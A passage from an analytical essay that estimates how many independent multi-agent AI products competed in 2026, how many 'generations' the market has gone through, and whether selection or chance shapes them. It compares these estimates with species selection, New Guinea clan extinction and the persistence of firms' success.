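Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version without a market that removed two agents at random each round and chose the parents of their replacements at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it was half as large as the rise under selection. The model that rewrote the instructions may have tended to add requests for more careful work. If so, part of the improvement in the market came from how the model wrote new variants, not from which agents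 went bankrupt. The market that punished mistakes still ended with significantly higher accuracy than the version without a market.

The experiment tested 20 single agents with one fixed way of earning money, not a market of five collectives. It therefore shows that a market can sort designed variants, but not that the market for AI collectives does.

Lo and Zhao compare the speed of selection and design in a mathematical model. Suppose that in each generation, buyers want careful teams with a probability of 80% and fast ones with a probability of 20%, and that teams of the other kind leave no successors. In the long run, a line of teams grows fastest if 80% of its teams are careful, since a line with only one kind will eventually die out. A line that splits its teams equally grows about 18% more slowly per generation. If the best line starts with 1% of all teams, selection alone will take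 about 24 generations to bring it to half. But if designers can learn from what buyers want, they can change the equal line's split themselves. With only five collectives, a design can't start at 1%, because one collective is already 20% of the total. If no collective has the design, selection can't favour it until somebody invents it.

In the full model, adaptation is fastest when agents produce several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, provided that they learn well enough. But if the test rewards the wrong thing, trying more variants brings the agents to the wrong design sooner. Selection can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly, because it depends on what happens to the agents and not on their test scores. Among a few AI collectives, the error may never be corrected, because if every company has copied the wrong design, there is no better one left for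 the market to select.

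## How many independent AI competitors and generations there have been

Most examples so far have used five collectives, which is close to the real number in late 2026. The real number ranges from two to seven, depending on which products count as teams and which count as separate. The number of generations so far is far less certain. It is a seventh of a generation by one count and more than a hundred generations by another.

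### The products on the market

A product counts as a team here only if it puts several agents to work on the same job. This excludes single assistants, as well as software, such as Conductor and Microsoft's Agent Framework, that customers use to build and run their own teams.

Seven products meet the condition. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, gives its team's launch date in *Agent Swarm*. Two more products come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. xAI's *Release Notes* gives their launch dates. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* dates Anthropic's agent teams to 5 February 2026. OpenAI and Google had their products on the market by 16 March, when the programmer Willison (2026) listed coding tools that work this way.

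| Product | Launched | Models so far | How the team works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 2023, as a coding assistant | Several companies' models | Many agents work in parallel |
| Agent Swarm (Moonshot AI) | 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K3 | A lead agent directs up to 300 others |
| Agent teams in Claude Code (Anthropic) | 5 February 2026 | Claude models | A lead agent sets tasks, and teammates write to one another |
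| Grok 4.20 Multi-agent (xAI) | 10 March 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 4 or 16 agents discuss a question, and a leader writes the answer |
| Codex subagents (OpenAI) | By 16 March 2026 | GPT models, among them GPT-6 Astra | A main agent starts specialised agents and merges their results |
| Gemini subagents (Google) | By 16 March 2026 | Gemini models | A main agent hands work to others |
| Grok Build (xAI) | 14 May 2026 | Grok Build 0.1, Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | A main agent hands parts of a job to specialised agents |

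The seven systems don't all compete for the same customers. Grok 4.20 Multi-agent answers research questions, and Moonshot AI advertises Agent Swarm mostly for large-scale searching, reading and writing. The other five are mainly for programmers.

Most of the seven use subagents, which do a piece of work and report back to the agent that started them. Anthropic sells both subagents and agent teams. Unlike subagents, the members of an agent team are separate copies of Claude Code that can write to each other without going through the lead, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. If the table included only collectives whose agents talk among themselves, it would have about two products, Anthropic's agent teams and xAI's research team. Anthropic labels agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default, and xAI's *Multi Agent* describes the research team as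 a beta. OpenAI has subagents on by default, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

The products were alike almost from the start. Willison wrote in March that support for subagents was already widespread among coding agents. Three of the seven products had launched in the previous seven weeks, and none of the seven had left the market. Selection among these products can't explain the resemblance, because selection only works after some products have done worse than others. Their makers either copied one another or had the same idea independently.

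Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* traces the idea for its agent swarm to June 2025, when an employee was writing rules to make Kimi collect daily stock-market news. At about the hundredth line, she realised that she was building a team of agents by hand, and wondered why the model couldn't organise the team itself. The company then trained the lead agent to divide up work and left the other agents unchanged, so that any success or failure would be due to the lead's decisions. At first it rewarded the lead partly for running agents in parallel and for getting subtasks finished. Without those rewards, the lead might have given the whole job to one agent or created pointless subtasks. As training went on, Moonshot AI shifted the weight to the quality of the result. If the story is accurate, one of the seven designs came about partly by chance, through an employee's work on a routine task.

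A trait such as checking can also vary within one product. In Claude Code, a user can make a teammate write a plan before it changes any code, but the software approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead agent reading it. A user who wants a real check can add a rule that stops a teammate from marking a task as complete and sends back comments. Two customers of the same product may therefore check very different shares of their code. xAI gives its customers less choice. They can pick 4 or 16 agents and normally see only the leader's work.

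### What became of Cursor

Only one of the seven products has stopped being separate. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Advisor Perspectives, *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*, 2026). On 30 November it renamed Cursor to Grok Build, which was already the name of xAI's own coding tool. The renamed product kept "the agent harness that made it popular" (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and controls its steps, so it contains much of a team's organisation. Cursor's harness now also runs xAI's older tool, which works in the terminal and has kept its interface (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026).

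This event can support opposite conclusions. Someone tracking brand names would record that Cursor disappeared and Grok Build survived, while someone tracking harnesses would record that Cursor's way of running agents spread to a second tool and displaced what was there before. The second description is closer to what group-level selection is about, because the trait in question is organisation, not the name.

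Failure was not the reason Cursor disappeared either. According to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue in the less than seven weeks between the takeover and the end of September. Cursor had also acquired Graphite in December 2025 and Firetiger on 13 August 2026, the day before its own sale closed, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Takeovers like these reduce the number of independent companies, but they are not evidence that the acquired companies were badly organised.

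Two weeks after the sale, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI later extended the deadline without setting a new one. In June 2025, Anthropic had similarly cut off the coding company Windsurf after learning that OpenAI meant to buy it, though that purchase then fell through. In both cases a supplier reacted to an actual or planned change of owner, so a team could have lost its model no matter how well it divided its work.

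After the merger, there are six products from five companies, because SpaceX owns both Grok Build and Grok 4.20 Multi-agent. The technology site tbreak counts only three competitors in coding that own both the model and the tool.

### Concentration

In these counts, a product with a million customers has the same weight as one with a hundred. The usual correction is the effective number 1/Σp², where p is each product's market share and Σ is the sum over all products.

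The available figures for real AI products can't be turned into market shares, so suppose five products have shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The squares of the shares add up to 0.285, which is the chance that two randomly chosen customers use the same product. The effective number of products is 1/0.285, or about 3.5, because two customers would be just as likely to use the same product if there were 3.5 products with equal shares. The same calculation gave an effective number of two for the companies whose models developers build on most. The effective number measures how much of the market depends on the decisions of a few owners.

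Amplifying's *Grok Build* shows why. Amplifying ranks 35 coding agents, partly by how much public code each has provably written. Grok Build leaves no mark on the code it writes, so it has no measurable share and ranks 34th, although Amplifying warns that this is not a sign of low usage. For agents that do leave a mark, some estimates vary by 30 to 40% between measurements. Other figures use different units. Enterprise DNA, a directory of AI models, lists 91.5 million tokens a day for Grok 4.20 Multi-agent on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. This count excludes customers who use xAI directly. Cursor's $608 million covers the whole product, including customers who never run more than one agent.

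Better data might not change the answer much. In the invented market, the effective number would fall from 3.5 to 3.1 if the leader's true usage were 40% higher than measured, and rise to 3.9 if it were 40% lower. Whether subagents count as a team makes a bigger difference than either error.

### The rate of drift

Concentration describes the market at one moment, whereas drift depends on which products leave successors. The effective number for drift is

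Ne = (m − 1)/V

where m is the number of groups and V is the variance in how many successors they leave. The formula assumes that the number of groups stays the same, so the average group leaves one successor.

The formula for the effective population size, Ne, comes from counting pairs of successors. Suppose five products leave 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 successors. The five successors form ten pairs, and three of those pairs share a parent, so the chance that two successors share a parent is 0.3. In the simplest model of drift that chance is 1/Ne, so Ne is 1/0.3, or 3.3. The formula gives the same answer. The products' numbers of successors differ from the average of one by 2, 0, 0, −1 and −1, and the squares of these differences average 1.2. Dividing the number of products minus one by this average gives 4/1.2, or 3.3.

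If each successor's parent were drawn at random with equal odds, V would average 0.8 and the effective number would be five. If one product were the parent of all five successors, V would be 4 and the effective number would be one. Market share affects drift if popular products become parents more often. If a product's chance of being each successor's parent equals its market share, the shares above give an effective number of 3.5 for drift as well.

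We can estimate Ne for the real products by tracing their harnesses. We count the seven tools running before the takeover as parents and the seven running now as successors. Cursor's harness left two successors, the editor and the terminal tool. The old Grok Build harness left none, and the other five left one each. Of the 21 possible pairs of successors, only one shares a parent, so Ne is 21.

The effective number is three times the real one because nearly all the products carried on, so their fortunes differed much less than in a lottery. The takeover replaced one harness in seven and removed about 5% of the variety that the products could have had. Six more replacements like it would complete one turnover of the market, and about 29% of the variety would be gone in total. A population with an effective number of three and a half loses that much per generation. This is half the number of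 products, as in the Moran process.

One takeover is a poor basis for an estimate. The formula also doesn't account for why products leave different numbers of successors. If Cursor's harness spread because it was better, the variance reflects selection as well as luck.

### Shared models and common shocks

Even products of equal size may not be independent. Suppose that the success of any two products has a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their fortunes are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If the success of one product has a variance of σ², the average over m products has a variance of σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m. Independent products would give σ²/m. The number of independent cases is therefore

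m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

which is the formula used earlier for copies of one product. Eight products with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 8/4.5, or 1.8 independent ones. Adding products hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, or two in this case.

Shared base models are one reason for such correlations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). According to OpenAI, Cognition began building the model into its coding agent Devin the same day. Devin competes with OpenAI's own Codex, and if Astra has a weakness, both products have it. Cursor and the original Grok Build also shared a model, even before they had the same owner. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), xAI trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor and released it in both tools in July.

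Teams that share a model can also all lose it at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company saw no choice but to disable both models for all users (Fortune, 2026). Every team that ran on Fable 5 lost its model that evening, whether or not its agents checked one another's work. Older Claude models stayed available, so the teams could continue with a weaker one, which keeps the correlation between their failures below 1.

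Correlation does more harm in some cases than in others. A shock that hits all products equally, such as a rise in the price of computing, makes it harder to learn whether teams of agents do well in general. But it leaves the products' relative success unchanged, so it causes neither selection nor drift. It also cancels out when we compare one product with another, as the bad vitamins did in the quail experiment.

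Shocks that hit some products and spare others are worse. Suppose four of eight products run on one company's model and check their code, while the other four run on another company's model and don't check theirs. If a government withdraws the first model, checking disappears from the market, even though the order had nothing to do with checking. A study of whether checking helps would have only two independent cases to compare, instead of eight. And if one order removes four products together, drift works as fast as in a market with two products.

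The big companies are less exposed to one another than this example suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Moonshot AI make their own models, and it is mainly firms such as Cognition that depend on a competitor. IDC expects this dependence to shrink. Its *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says that OpenAI's decision turns access to models into a weapon and pushes companies to tie their models and harnesses more closely together.

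That could leave fewer products that are more independent of each other. To illustrate with invented numbers, six products with a correlation of 0.4 count as two independent cases, while five with a correlation of 0.1 count as 3.6. The true correlation is hard to estimate from less than a year of history with only a few sizable shocks.

Products can also become alike in how they are organised while still succeeding or failing separately. 凤凰网 reports that Grok Build can import a customer's settings from Claude Code and continue work begun in Claude Code or Codex. Its makers presumably want to make switching easy. A customer who switches brings along part of the old team's organisation, which leaves less variation between the two products for selection to act on.

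### Generations by replacement

If a new product replaces one of five products each year, the market goes through 0.2 collective generations a year, so a full generation takes five years.

The real market has moved at about that pace. In the ten months after Agent Swarm's launch, one of seven products stopped being a separate product. That is 0.14 of a generation, or about one generation every six years. The estimate depends on a single, debatable event. If SpaceX had kept Cursor's name, the count would be zero, and if we count harnesses, the lost product was the original Grok Build.

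It is sometimes unclear whether one product has replaced another. In February 2026, OpenAI launched a Codex app for Mac that could run several coding agents at once. According to 9to5Mac, that app in effect became the new ChatGPT desktop app in July, and OpenAI renamed the old desktop app ChatGPT Classic. This could be seen as a new product replacing an old one, an old product under a new name, or a merger of two products.

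At one generation every six years, there is too little time for the strong-selection view to hold. With an effective number of five, the 18 generations needed at a selection differential of 0.3 would take more than a century, and even the two needed at a differential of 1 would take around 12 years.

Slow turnover doesn't prove the chance view right about the past, though. Drift also depends on some products being discontinued and others having successors, so it can have removed only a few per cent of the variety so far. The chance model may well predict who will be left in ten years. But the range of teams on sale in December 2026 is still mostly the range that engineers launched, which favours the view that design and copying matter most.

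### Generations by version

Companies replace versions of a product much faster than the market replaces products. Moonshot AI's first Agent Swarm ran on Kimi K2.5 and could direct up to 100 agents, according to the company's *Kimi K2.5*. In April, the company moved it to K2.6 and raised the limit to 300. It released K3 on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis, and later moved Agent Swarm to that model too. If each new model starts a generation, Agent Swarm has completed two generations in ten months.

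The number depends heavily on the product and on what counts as a version.

| What starts a new generation | What happened in 2026 | Generations completed |
|---|---|---|
| One product replaces another | Cursor became part of Grok Build | 0.14 |
| Grok 4.20 Multi-agent gets a new model | It still runs on Grok 4.20 | 0 |
| Agent Swarm gets a new model | K2.5 gave way to K2.6, then K3 | 2 |
| Grok Build gets a new model | Grok Build 0.1 gave way to Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | 3 |
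| Anthropic releases a new Claude Code | Version numbers ran from 2.1.186 to 2.1.296 or higher | Up to 110 |

The last row is partly justified, because some of those releases changed how teams work. In version 2.1.251, for example, Anthropic changed the order of the rules Claude Code uses to pick a model for each teammate. Before that, one general setting overrode the model the user had asked for when starting the teammate. Most releases surely changed far less.

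xAI's research team is at the other extreme. The company has released three newer general models since March without building a multi-agent version of any of them. The original is still available, and Gupta, in *xAI models*, lists it as active alongside a long row of retired Grok models. It has been on the market for almost nine months and, by this count, has no offspring.

If each version counted as a generation in the breeder's equation, time would be much less of a problem. At Agent Swarm's pace of a little over two versions a year, 18 generations would take about eight years instead of a century, and two would take less than a year. Counting this way therefore seems to favour the strong-selection view.

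But updating a product is not selection between products. When Moonshot AI moves Agent Swarm from K2.5 to K2.6 and Anthropic updates Claude Code, each product leaves exactly one successor, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero. The rise from 100 agents to 300 falls entirely under the equation's other term. There is also no drift between products, because V is zero. If all seven companies updated their products every week for a year and no customer switched, there would be hundreds of versions but no competition between products.

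If a company chooses each new version from many candidates, selection happens in the company's own tests. This supports the view that products are the wrong thing to count.

Frequent updates can even weaken selection between products, because each update may remove whatever made a product successful. If a generation of products lasts six years and each product gets a new version a little over twice a year, there are about 14 versions in a generation. Suppose each new version has a 90% chance of keeping a given feature of the team. The chance that the feature lasts through all 14 is 0.9^14, or about 23%. If customers chose a product for its checking agent, there is then about a 77% chance that the agent will be gone by the time anyone bases a new product on that plan.

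The teams turn over even faster. When a user ends a session in Claude Code, the software deletes the team's configuration, and the next session starts a new team. A busy office could create dozens of teams in a day. Users can save and reuse a description of a role, such as a security reviewer, but otherwise each generation inherits little from the last.

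## What species, human groups and firms show

Ten months of history, with one merger, is too little to tell whether chance or selection will shape AI collectives. Other populations of groups are much older, and researchers have something to count in them. Palaeontologists have asked the same question about species, anthropologists about clans and economists about companies.

### Species drift

Species split and die out, and a new species usually resembles the one it came from, so selection could in principle act on species as it does on organisms. The idea grew out of a 1972 paper in which Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that most species hardly change between their first appearance and their extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Macroevolution* (2019) explains that this stability makes a species look rather like an organism, with speciation as its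 reproduction and extinction as its death. In 1975 the palaeontologist Steven Stanley named the process species selection.

Stanley also described species selection's chance counterpart, which Gould and others called species drift. If species split or die out by luck, the traits of the lucky ones become more common. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, treats the wide variety of events that can befall a species over geological time as luck. He quotes the philosopher Derek Turner's remark that "contingency is to species selection as drift is to selection".

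Gould expected drift to matter more among species than among organisms, because most clades (groups of related species) contain only a few species at any one time. In 1977 he and four colleagues published a computer simulation of evolution without natural selection. Its clades averaged about four species, and the smaller ones were more likely to die out and to change in composition by chance. Stanley and others objected that four species was too few to represent whole orders of animals, but Jablonski thinks it is about right for most genera.

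The Moran process illustrates how much faster small clades drift. Four species lose 41% of their variation on average after four replacements, while a hundred species lose only 2% after 100 replacements.

Drift can also affect later evolution. In Jablonski's example, some species in a clade of sea snails have larvae that travel far, and others have larvae that stay nearby. If the second kind becomes more common by chance, the whole clade may form new species at a different rate.

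Carl Simpson and Johannes Müller disagree with Gould about how much drift matters. According to Jablonski, they argue that species drift must be a minor factor because the fossil record contains few sustained trends. Their reasoning is presumably that random changes accumulate, so a clade that drifts strongly will sometimes move a long way in one direction. But steady selection should produce sustained trends even more reliably than drift. If such trends are rare, that counts at least as much against the idea that selection among species usually pushes in one direction for long.

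### The effective number of species

Chevin (2016), in *Species selection and random drift in macroevolution*, used a diffusion model to calculate how strongly selection and drift should change the share of species with a trait. In the model, selection moves the share steadily in one direction, while drift makes it fluctuate at random. The strength of both is determined by net diversification, which is the rate at which species split minus the rate at which they die out, and turnover, which is the sum of those two rates.

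Kaj, Glémin and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of diversity-dependent species evolution using concepts in population genetics*, derive the same kind of model with more mathematical care. Suppose a clade has R species, some with trait 0 and the rest with trait 1. If β₀ and β₁ are the net diversification rates and τ₀ and τ₁ the turnover rates of the two kinds, the selective advantage of trait 0 is

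γ = (β₀ − β₁) − (τ₀ − τ₁)/R

The first part is expected, since species that multiply faster become more common. The second part is a penalty for high turnover, and it comes from arithmetic. Suppose five of ten species have the trait. If one of those five splits, the trait's share rises to 6/11, or 54.5%. If one dies out, the share falls to 4/9, or 44.4%. The fall is larger than the rise, so if species with the trait split and die out often, its share will fall on average even when splits and extinctions are equally likely.

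The penalty for higher turnover shrinks as the clade grows. If a trait raises net diversification by 0.02 per million years but also raises turnover by 0.1, its advantage is 0.019 among 100 species, zero among five, and negative among three.

Kaj and colleagues also give the effective number of species. If P is the share of species with trait 0, then

Ne = R / (τ₀(1 − P) + τ₁P)

The effective number is the number of species divided by an average turnover rate. The average weights each trait's rate by the other trait's share, because a chance event changes the proportions more when it happens to a rare type than to a common one. For example, if each of 20 species has a 10% chance of splitting and a 10% chance of dying out per million years, turnover is 0.2 and the effective number is 100. Drift then removes about 1% of the variation every million years. Species in this clade last ten million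 years on average, and in that time drift removes about a tenth of the variation, as it would in one generation with an effective number of ten, which is half the number of species, as in the Moran process.

Among AI products, one of seven harnesses disappeared in ten months and another gained a second tool, so turnover was 2/7. The formula then gives an effective number of 24.5, fairly close to the 21 found earlier by counting successors.

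Turnover can also affect which type wins. Suppose two types of species have the same net diversification rate, each starts with half the clade, and one has twice the turnover of the other. If one type eventually takes over, the high-turnover type has a one-in-three chance of being the winner, according to a formula that Kaj and colleagues trace to the geneticist John Gillespie. By the same arithmetic, a way of organising agents popular with short-lived start-ups could lose to one popular with stable companies, even if both kinds of team were equally successful on average.

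Selection is likely to be weaker among species than among organisms, for two reasons. Kaj and colleagues put the number of species that matter for these dynamics at 100 to 1,000, whereas the effective number of organisms in a species is usually well above 10,000. Traits are also less heritable among species, because a whole species may switch from one trait to another about as often as species split or die out, whereas mutation is normally slow compared with selection. AI products are an extreme case of this second problem. Moonshot AI has changed the model behind Agent Swarm twice, while nearly every product has stayed on the market.

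### Selection among species despite drift

Researchers have nevertheless found traits that affect how well species do. Simpson and Müller (2012), in *Species selection in the molecular age*, used a dated family tree based on DNA to estimate selection on two traits in labrid fishes, a family that includes wrasses and parrotfish. Species in which males and females differ in colour consistently diversified faster than species in which they look alike. The selective advantage of the second trait, a set of grinding jaws in the throat, fluctuated around zero, although such jaws seem likely to help. For about ten million years, species with these jaws diversified more slowly than those without.

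Judging a trait from one period of history can be misleading. Someone who observed only those ten million years would have concluded that grinding jaws are a handicap. Observers could misjudge checking among AI collectives in the same way if buyers' priorities change.

Geographic range is the best-studied trait of whole species. Species with wide ranges are more likely to survive, and related species have ranges more similar in size than chance would produce, so range meets Lewontin's conditions. Jablonski cites work on bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels, along the east and west coasts of North America. The ranges that these species occupied in the Pliocene, which ended about 2.6 million years ago, predict which of them survived, even though their history over the past few million years looks chaotic at first. The ranges also help to predict whether whole clades grew, held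 steady or declined.

Jablonski has a test for whether selection acts on a trait such as the size of a species' range or on something underneath it. The test is whether the trait has the same effect however it arises. It comes from an experiment in which a researcher bred fruit flies for large wings. Some flies got larger wings from larger cells and others from more cells, so the experiment selected for wing size and not for cell size or number. Likewise, wide-ranging species survive better whatever made their ranges wide.

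Applied to AI collectives, this test could show that organisation itself is not what is being selected. Suppose teams with few errors keep their customers, whether they avoid errors by checking or by running on a better model. Customers are then selecting for a low error rate, and checking is only one way to get it. If models improve until single agents rarely make mistakes, selection for checking could disappear even if customers still want the same thing.

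A trend is not enough to show selection either. The average mammal has become larger over time, but Jablonski thinks the best explanation is passive. Mammals began close to the smallest size a mammal can be, so their sizes could spread only upward. The most common size is still small, about 100 grams. Teams of agents also started near a lower limit, since a team needs at least two members. The average team could grow for years even if large teams had no advantage over small ones.

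Fossils and family trees can also support several explanations. In 2020, Stilianos Louca and Matthew Pennell raised the problem that many different histories of speciation and extinction sometimes fit the same data equally well, so nobody can tell which is true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Adding data from other sources can even increase the number of histories that fit.

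Selection among species is real for some traits, but researchers need large clades, or many clades, to detect it. Gould's expectation seems right for a single genus with four species. In *The case for species selection* (2016), a later defence of the idea, Simpson calls speciation and extinction potent means of evolution within a clade. That can be true of a clade with hundreds of species without being true of one with four.

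### Clans in New Guinea

Human groups replace one another much faster than species do. In an influential 1995 paper, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson tested whether groups do so fast enough for selection among them to spread customs. They used ethnographers' records of clans in New Guinea, where warfare was common. According to Turchin's summary in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, 18% of clans disappeared per 25-year generation among the Mae Enga, one of the strongest cases, while rates among other peoples ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cite the 1995 paper for a lower figure, 10% every 25 years.

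To estimate how fast a custom could spread at these rates, suppose that only clans without the custom die out, and that offshoots of the surviving clans replace them. If a share e of the clans without the custom dies out each generation, the ratio of clans with it to clans without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) per generation. For the custom to spread from 10% of clans to 90%, that ratio must rise from 1/9 to 9, or 81-fold.

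| Clans without the custom that die out in 25 years | Time to spread from 10% to 90% of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | 6,800 years |
| 10% | 1,000 years |
| 16.7% | 600 years |
| 31.3% | 290 years |

These are minimum times, because no real custom fully protects a clan from extinction. If a custom only halves the risk, the time rises from 600 years to about 1,150. That is faster than most genetic evolution but much slower than imitation, which can spread a custom to neighbours within a few years.

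If there were many clans, chance would be a smaller obstacle than time. In a Moran process, a custom that halves a clan's risk of extinction has the same effect as one that doubles its expected success. Such a custom is practically certain to take over if half of 100 clans have it, but takes over 80% of the time if two of four clans do.

However, an extinction rate only limits how much selection there could be. It doesn't show whether clans' customs affected which ones died out. A clan may lose a war because its enemies had more allies or because an epidemic had just killed its best fighters. If clans die out for reasons unrelated to their customs, a high extinction rate speeds up drift without favoring useful customs.

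*Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* explores that possibility with a model of Stone Age groups whose customs don't affect their survival. Frequent extinction of local groups reduced cultural diversity and slowed cumulative change. Very accurate copying had the same effect, as did a tendency to conform in some conditions. Archaeologists have sometimes attributed the long uniformity of Middle Palaeolithic tools to limited cognitive ability or strong conformity. The model offers another explanation, that small groups kept dying out and their inventions were lost with them. Uniformity among AI collectives could one day be just as hard to interpret, although the products on sale in 2026 were already alike before any had disappeared.

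### What counts as a human group

Turchin, who studies the rise of large states, objects that the New Guinea figures describe very small groups. Clans belong to tribes, tribes to dialect groups and dialect groups to language groups. Clans disappeared often, tribes less often and language groups hardly ever, since the island still has more than 1,000 languages. Most wars were between clans of the same people, who already shared most of their culture, so Turchin concludes that selection between cultures was very weak there. His theory would otherwise predict that such fierce warfare leads to large states, and he thinks the weak selection explains why it didn't.

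He contrasts this with the Eurasian steppe, where open grassland let a few peoples spread over thousands of kilometres and replace other peoples' languages with their own. The Scythians and other speakers of Iranian languages did so about three thousand years ago, followed by Turkic and Mongolic nomads.

Turchin's objection applies to AI products. Most of the six still on the market use a lead agent that hands work to others. If one of these replaces another, the amount of checking in the market may change, but competition can't select for or against a lead agent, because almost every competitor has one.

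It is also often unclear what an extinction removes. When a Mae Enga clan lost a war, most of its members usually survived and joined other clans where they had relatives. Zhang and Mace describe the same pattern elsewhere, and add that the winners' customs often spread while the losers' decline. That would be selection among groups even if few people died. But refugees can also bring customs with them, which makes the remaining clans more alike and leaves fewer differences for selection to act on.

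Richerson and colleagues then made a much stronger claim, that cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation. Tooby and Cosmides (2016) replied that the evidence was vague and not quantitative. In their view, it shows only that such selection is possible, which they had never denied, and Richerson and colleagues retreat from "essential" to asking readers to take the idea seriously. Fuentes and Kissel (2016) were friendlier but thought the article was not connected to the record of human evolution. They also said it misapplied F_ST, a statistic that measures the share of variation that lies between groups rather than within them.

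Selection between groups requires that the groups differ, and F_ST measures how much of the variation in a trait lies between groups. It is zero if every group has the same mix of people and one if each group is uniform and differs from the others. Teams whose members are identical agents would score close to one on any trait that differs between teams, far higher than human groups usually do. But a high score is not evidence that the trait affects success.

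*Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* describes what better evidence would require. The paper is about groups of lobster fishers, known as gangs, that defend stretches of coast. Researchers have to find a practice that differs between groups and show that it spreads from some groups more than from others, whether by imitation or because groups without it fail. Neighbours can copy a crew's use of radio because they can see the antenna on its boat. Good bookkeeping can't be seen from outside, and may spread only because gangs that never develop it tend to disappear.

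AI collectives have both kinds of trait. Anyone can see that a product runs several agents at once, and this feature spread to rivals within months. A company's rules for when its agents should check one another may be more like the bookkeeping. If so, selection among products is most likely to act on the parts of a team's organisation that outsiders can't see.

### Random walks among firms

Some companies stay ahead of their rivals for decades, which could result from selection or from chance. Denrell (2004), in *Random walks and sustained competitive advantage*, showed that this can happen even if no company is better than any other. A random walk moves up or down by chance from its current position. When rivals' positions follow random walks, one rival often stays ahead for a very long time.

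Suppose two equally good firms start level, and each year a coin toss moves one of them a step forward. The lead will probably change hands less often than most people would expect. Over 20 years, there is a 35% chance that one of the firms never falls behind, and only a 6% chance that each spends half the time in front. Luck accumulates, so a firm that wins the first few tosses stays ahead until it has lost that many more of the later tosses than it has won.

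Denrell applied this to a standard economic model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. When each firm's costs followed a random walk, profits looked persistent, as though some firms had lasting strengths. He concluded that persistent profits are not necessarily strong evidence that firms differed at the start.

Random walks also affect how we interpret survival. Denrell cites an earlier paper on this, Daniel Levinthal's *Random walks and organizational mortality*. In a simple version, every firm starts with enough money for one bad year, gains or loses the same amount each year with equal probability, and closes when it has nothing left. Half of the firms close in the first year. Of those still open, a quarter close in the third year, a sixth of the remainder in the fifth and an eighth of the remainder in the seventh. (In this version none can close in an even year.) Older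 firms look more and more robust because they have more money on average, even though every firm has the same odds of gaining or losing money each year.

An AI company's head start can grow in the same way, because a lucky early contract pays for more computing, which helps the company win the next one.

### How many great firms are more than lucky

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, compared US companies from 1965 to 2008 with a benchmark of this kind. They ranked firms each year by profit relative to assets and by Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Their benchmark was a Markov chain, in which a firm's rank next year depends only on its rank this year. Firms in the chain can have good and bad runs, but none has a lasting quality of its own.

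The researchers found more firms with lasting high performance than this process would produce, so this kind of luck can't account for all of them. But the process produced enough false positives to mislead many observers, so the researchers recommend much stricter standards for calling a firm great.

Ivey Business Journal's *Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio*, an article on a related study, reports just over 220,000 yearly observations of companies on US exchanges from 1966 to 2006. That is about 5,400 companies in an average year, 540 of them in the top tenth. If a firm in the top tenth has a 70% chance of staying there for another year, about 22 of the 540 will be there for ten years in a row even if none has any lasting quality. These firms would be false positives, and a test would have to require 19 years in a row to expect fewer than one.

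A firm may pass such a test because it owns a patent, a famous brand or a monopoly, not because it is well organised. The benchmark may also attribute too much to luck. Good firms tend to stay good from one year to the next partly because of real differences in quality, but the Markov chain treats that whole tendency as chance. The result is therefore evidence of lasting differences between firms, but it doesn't show how large they are or what causes them.

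### Whether the market rewards better firms with growth

Selection requires some firms to grow faster than others or found more successors, as well as staying profitable. If a good way of organising lasts for many years and makes a firm grow faster, firms that have it should keep outgrowing the rest, and past growth should help to predict future growth.

Firms do not seem to sustain fast growth often. *Level and Persistence of Growth* examined long-term growth in a broad range of listed companies, using several measures of operating performance. Firms that had grown fast for a long time were rare. The study found no persistence in long-term earnings growth beyond chance, and little ability to predict it even with a wide variety of other information.

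The two findings about firms are compatible. A company can be very profitable for 20 years and still sell to the same customers. Its organisation has then succeeded without spreading, like a species that survives for a long time without splitting. The selection differential in the breeder's equation depends on successors, so long, profitable survival contributes little to it.

Low persistence doesn't prove that selection among firms is absent. The study covered only companies large enough to sell shares to the public, so it left out the failures of small ones, where selection may be strongest. Earnings are also a poor substitute for productivity. Testing for selection directly would mean checking whether firms that produce more with the same resources gain market share. Copying could also hide selection. If rivals adopt a better practice within two years, the firm that invented it will grow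 faster than they do only for those two years. That would fit Yudkowsky's view that companies improve mainly because people design and copy things.

### Comparing the three with AI products

| | Species | New Guinea clans | US companies |
|---|---|---|---|
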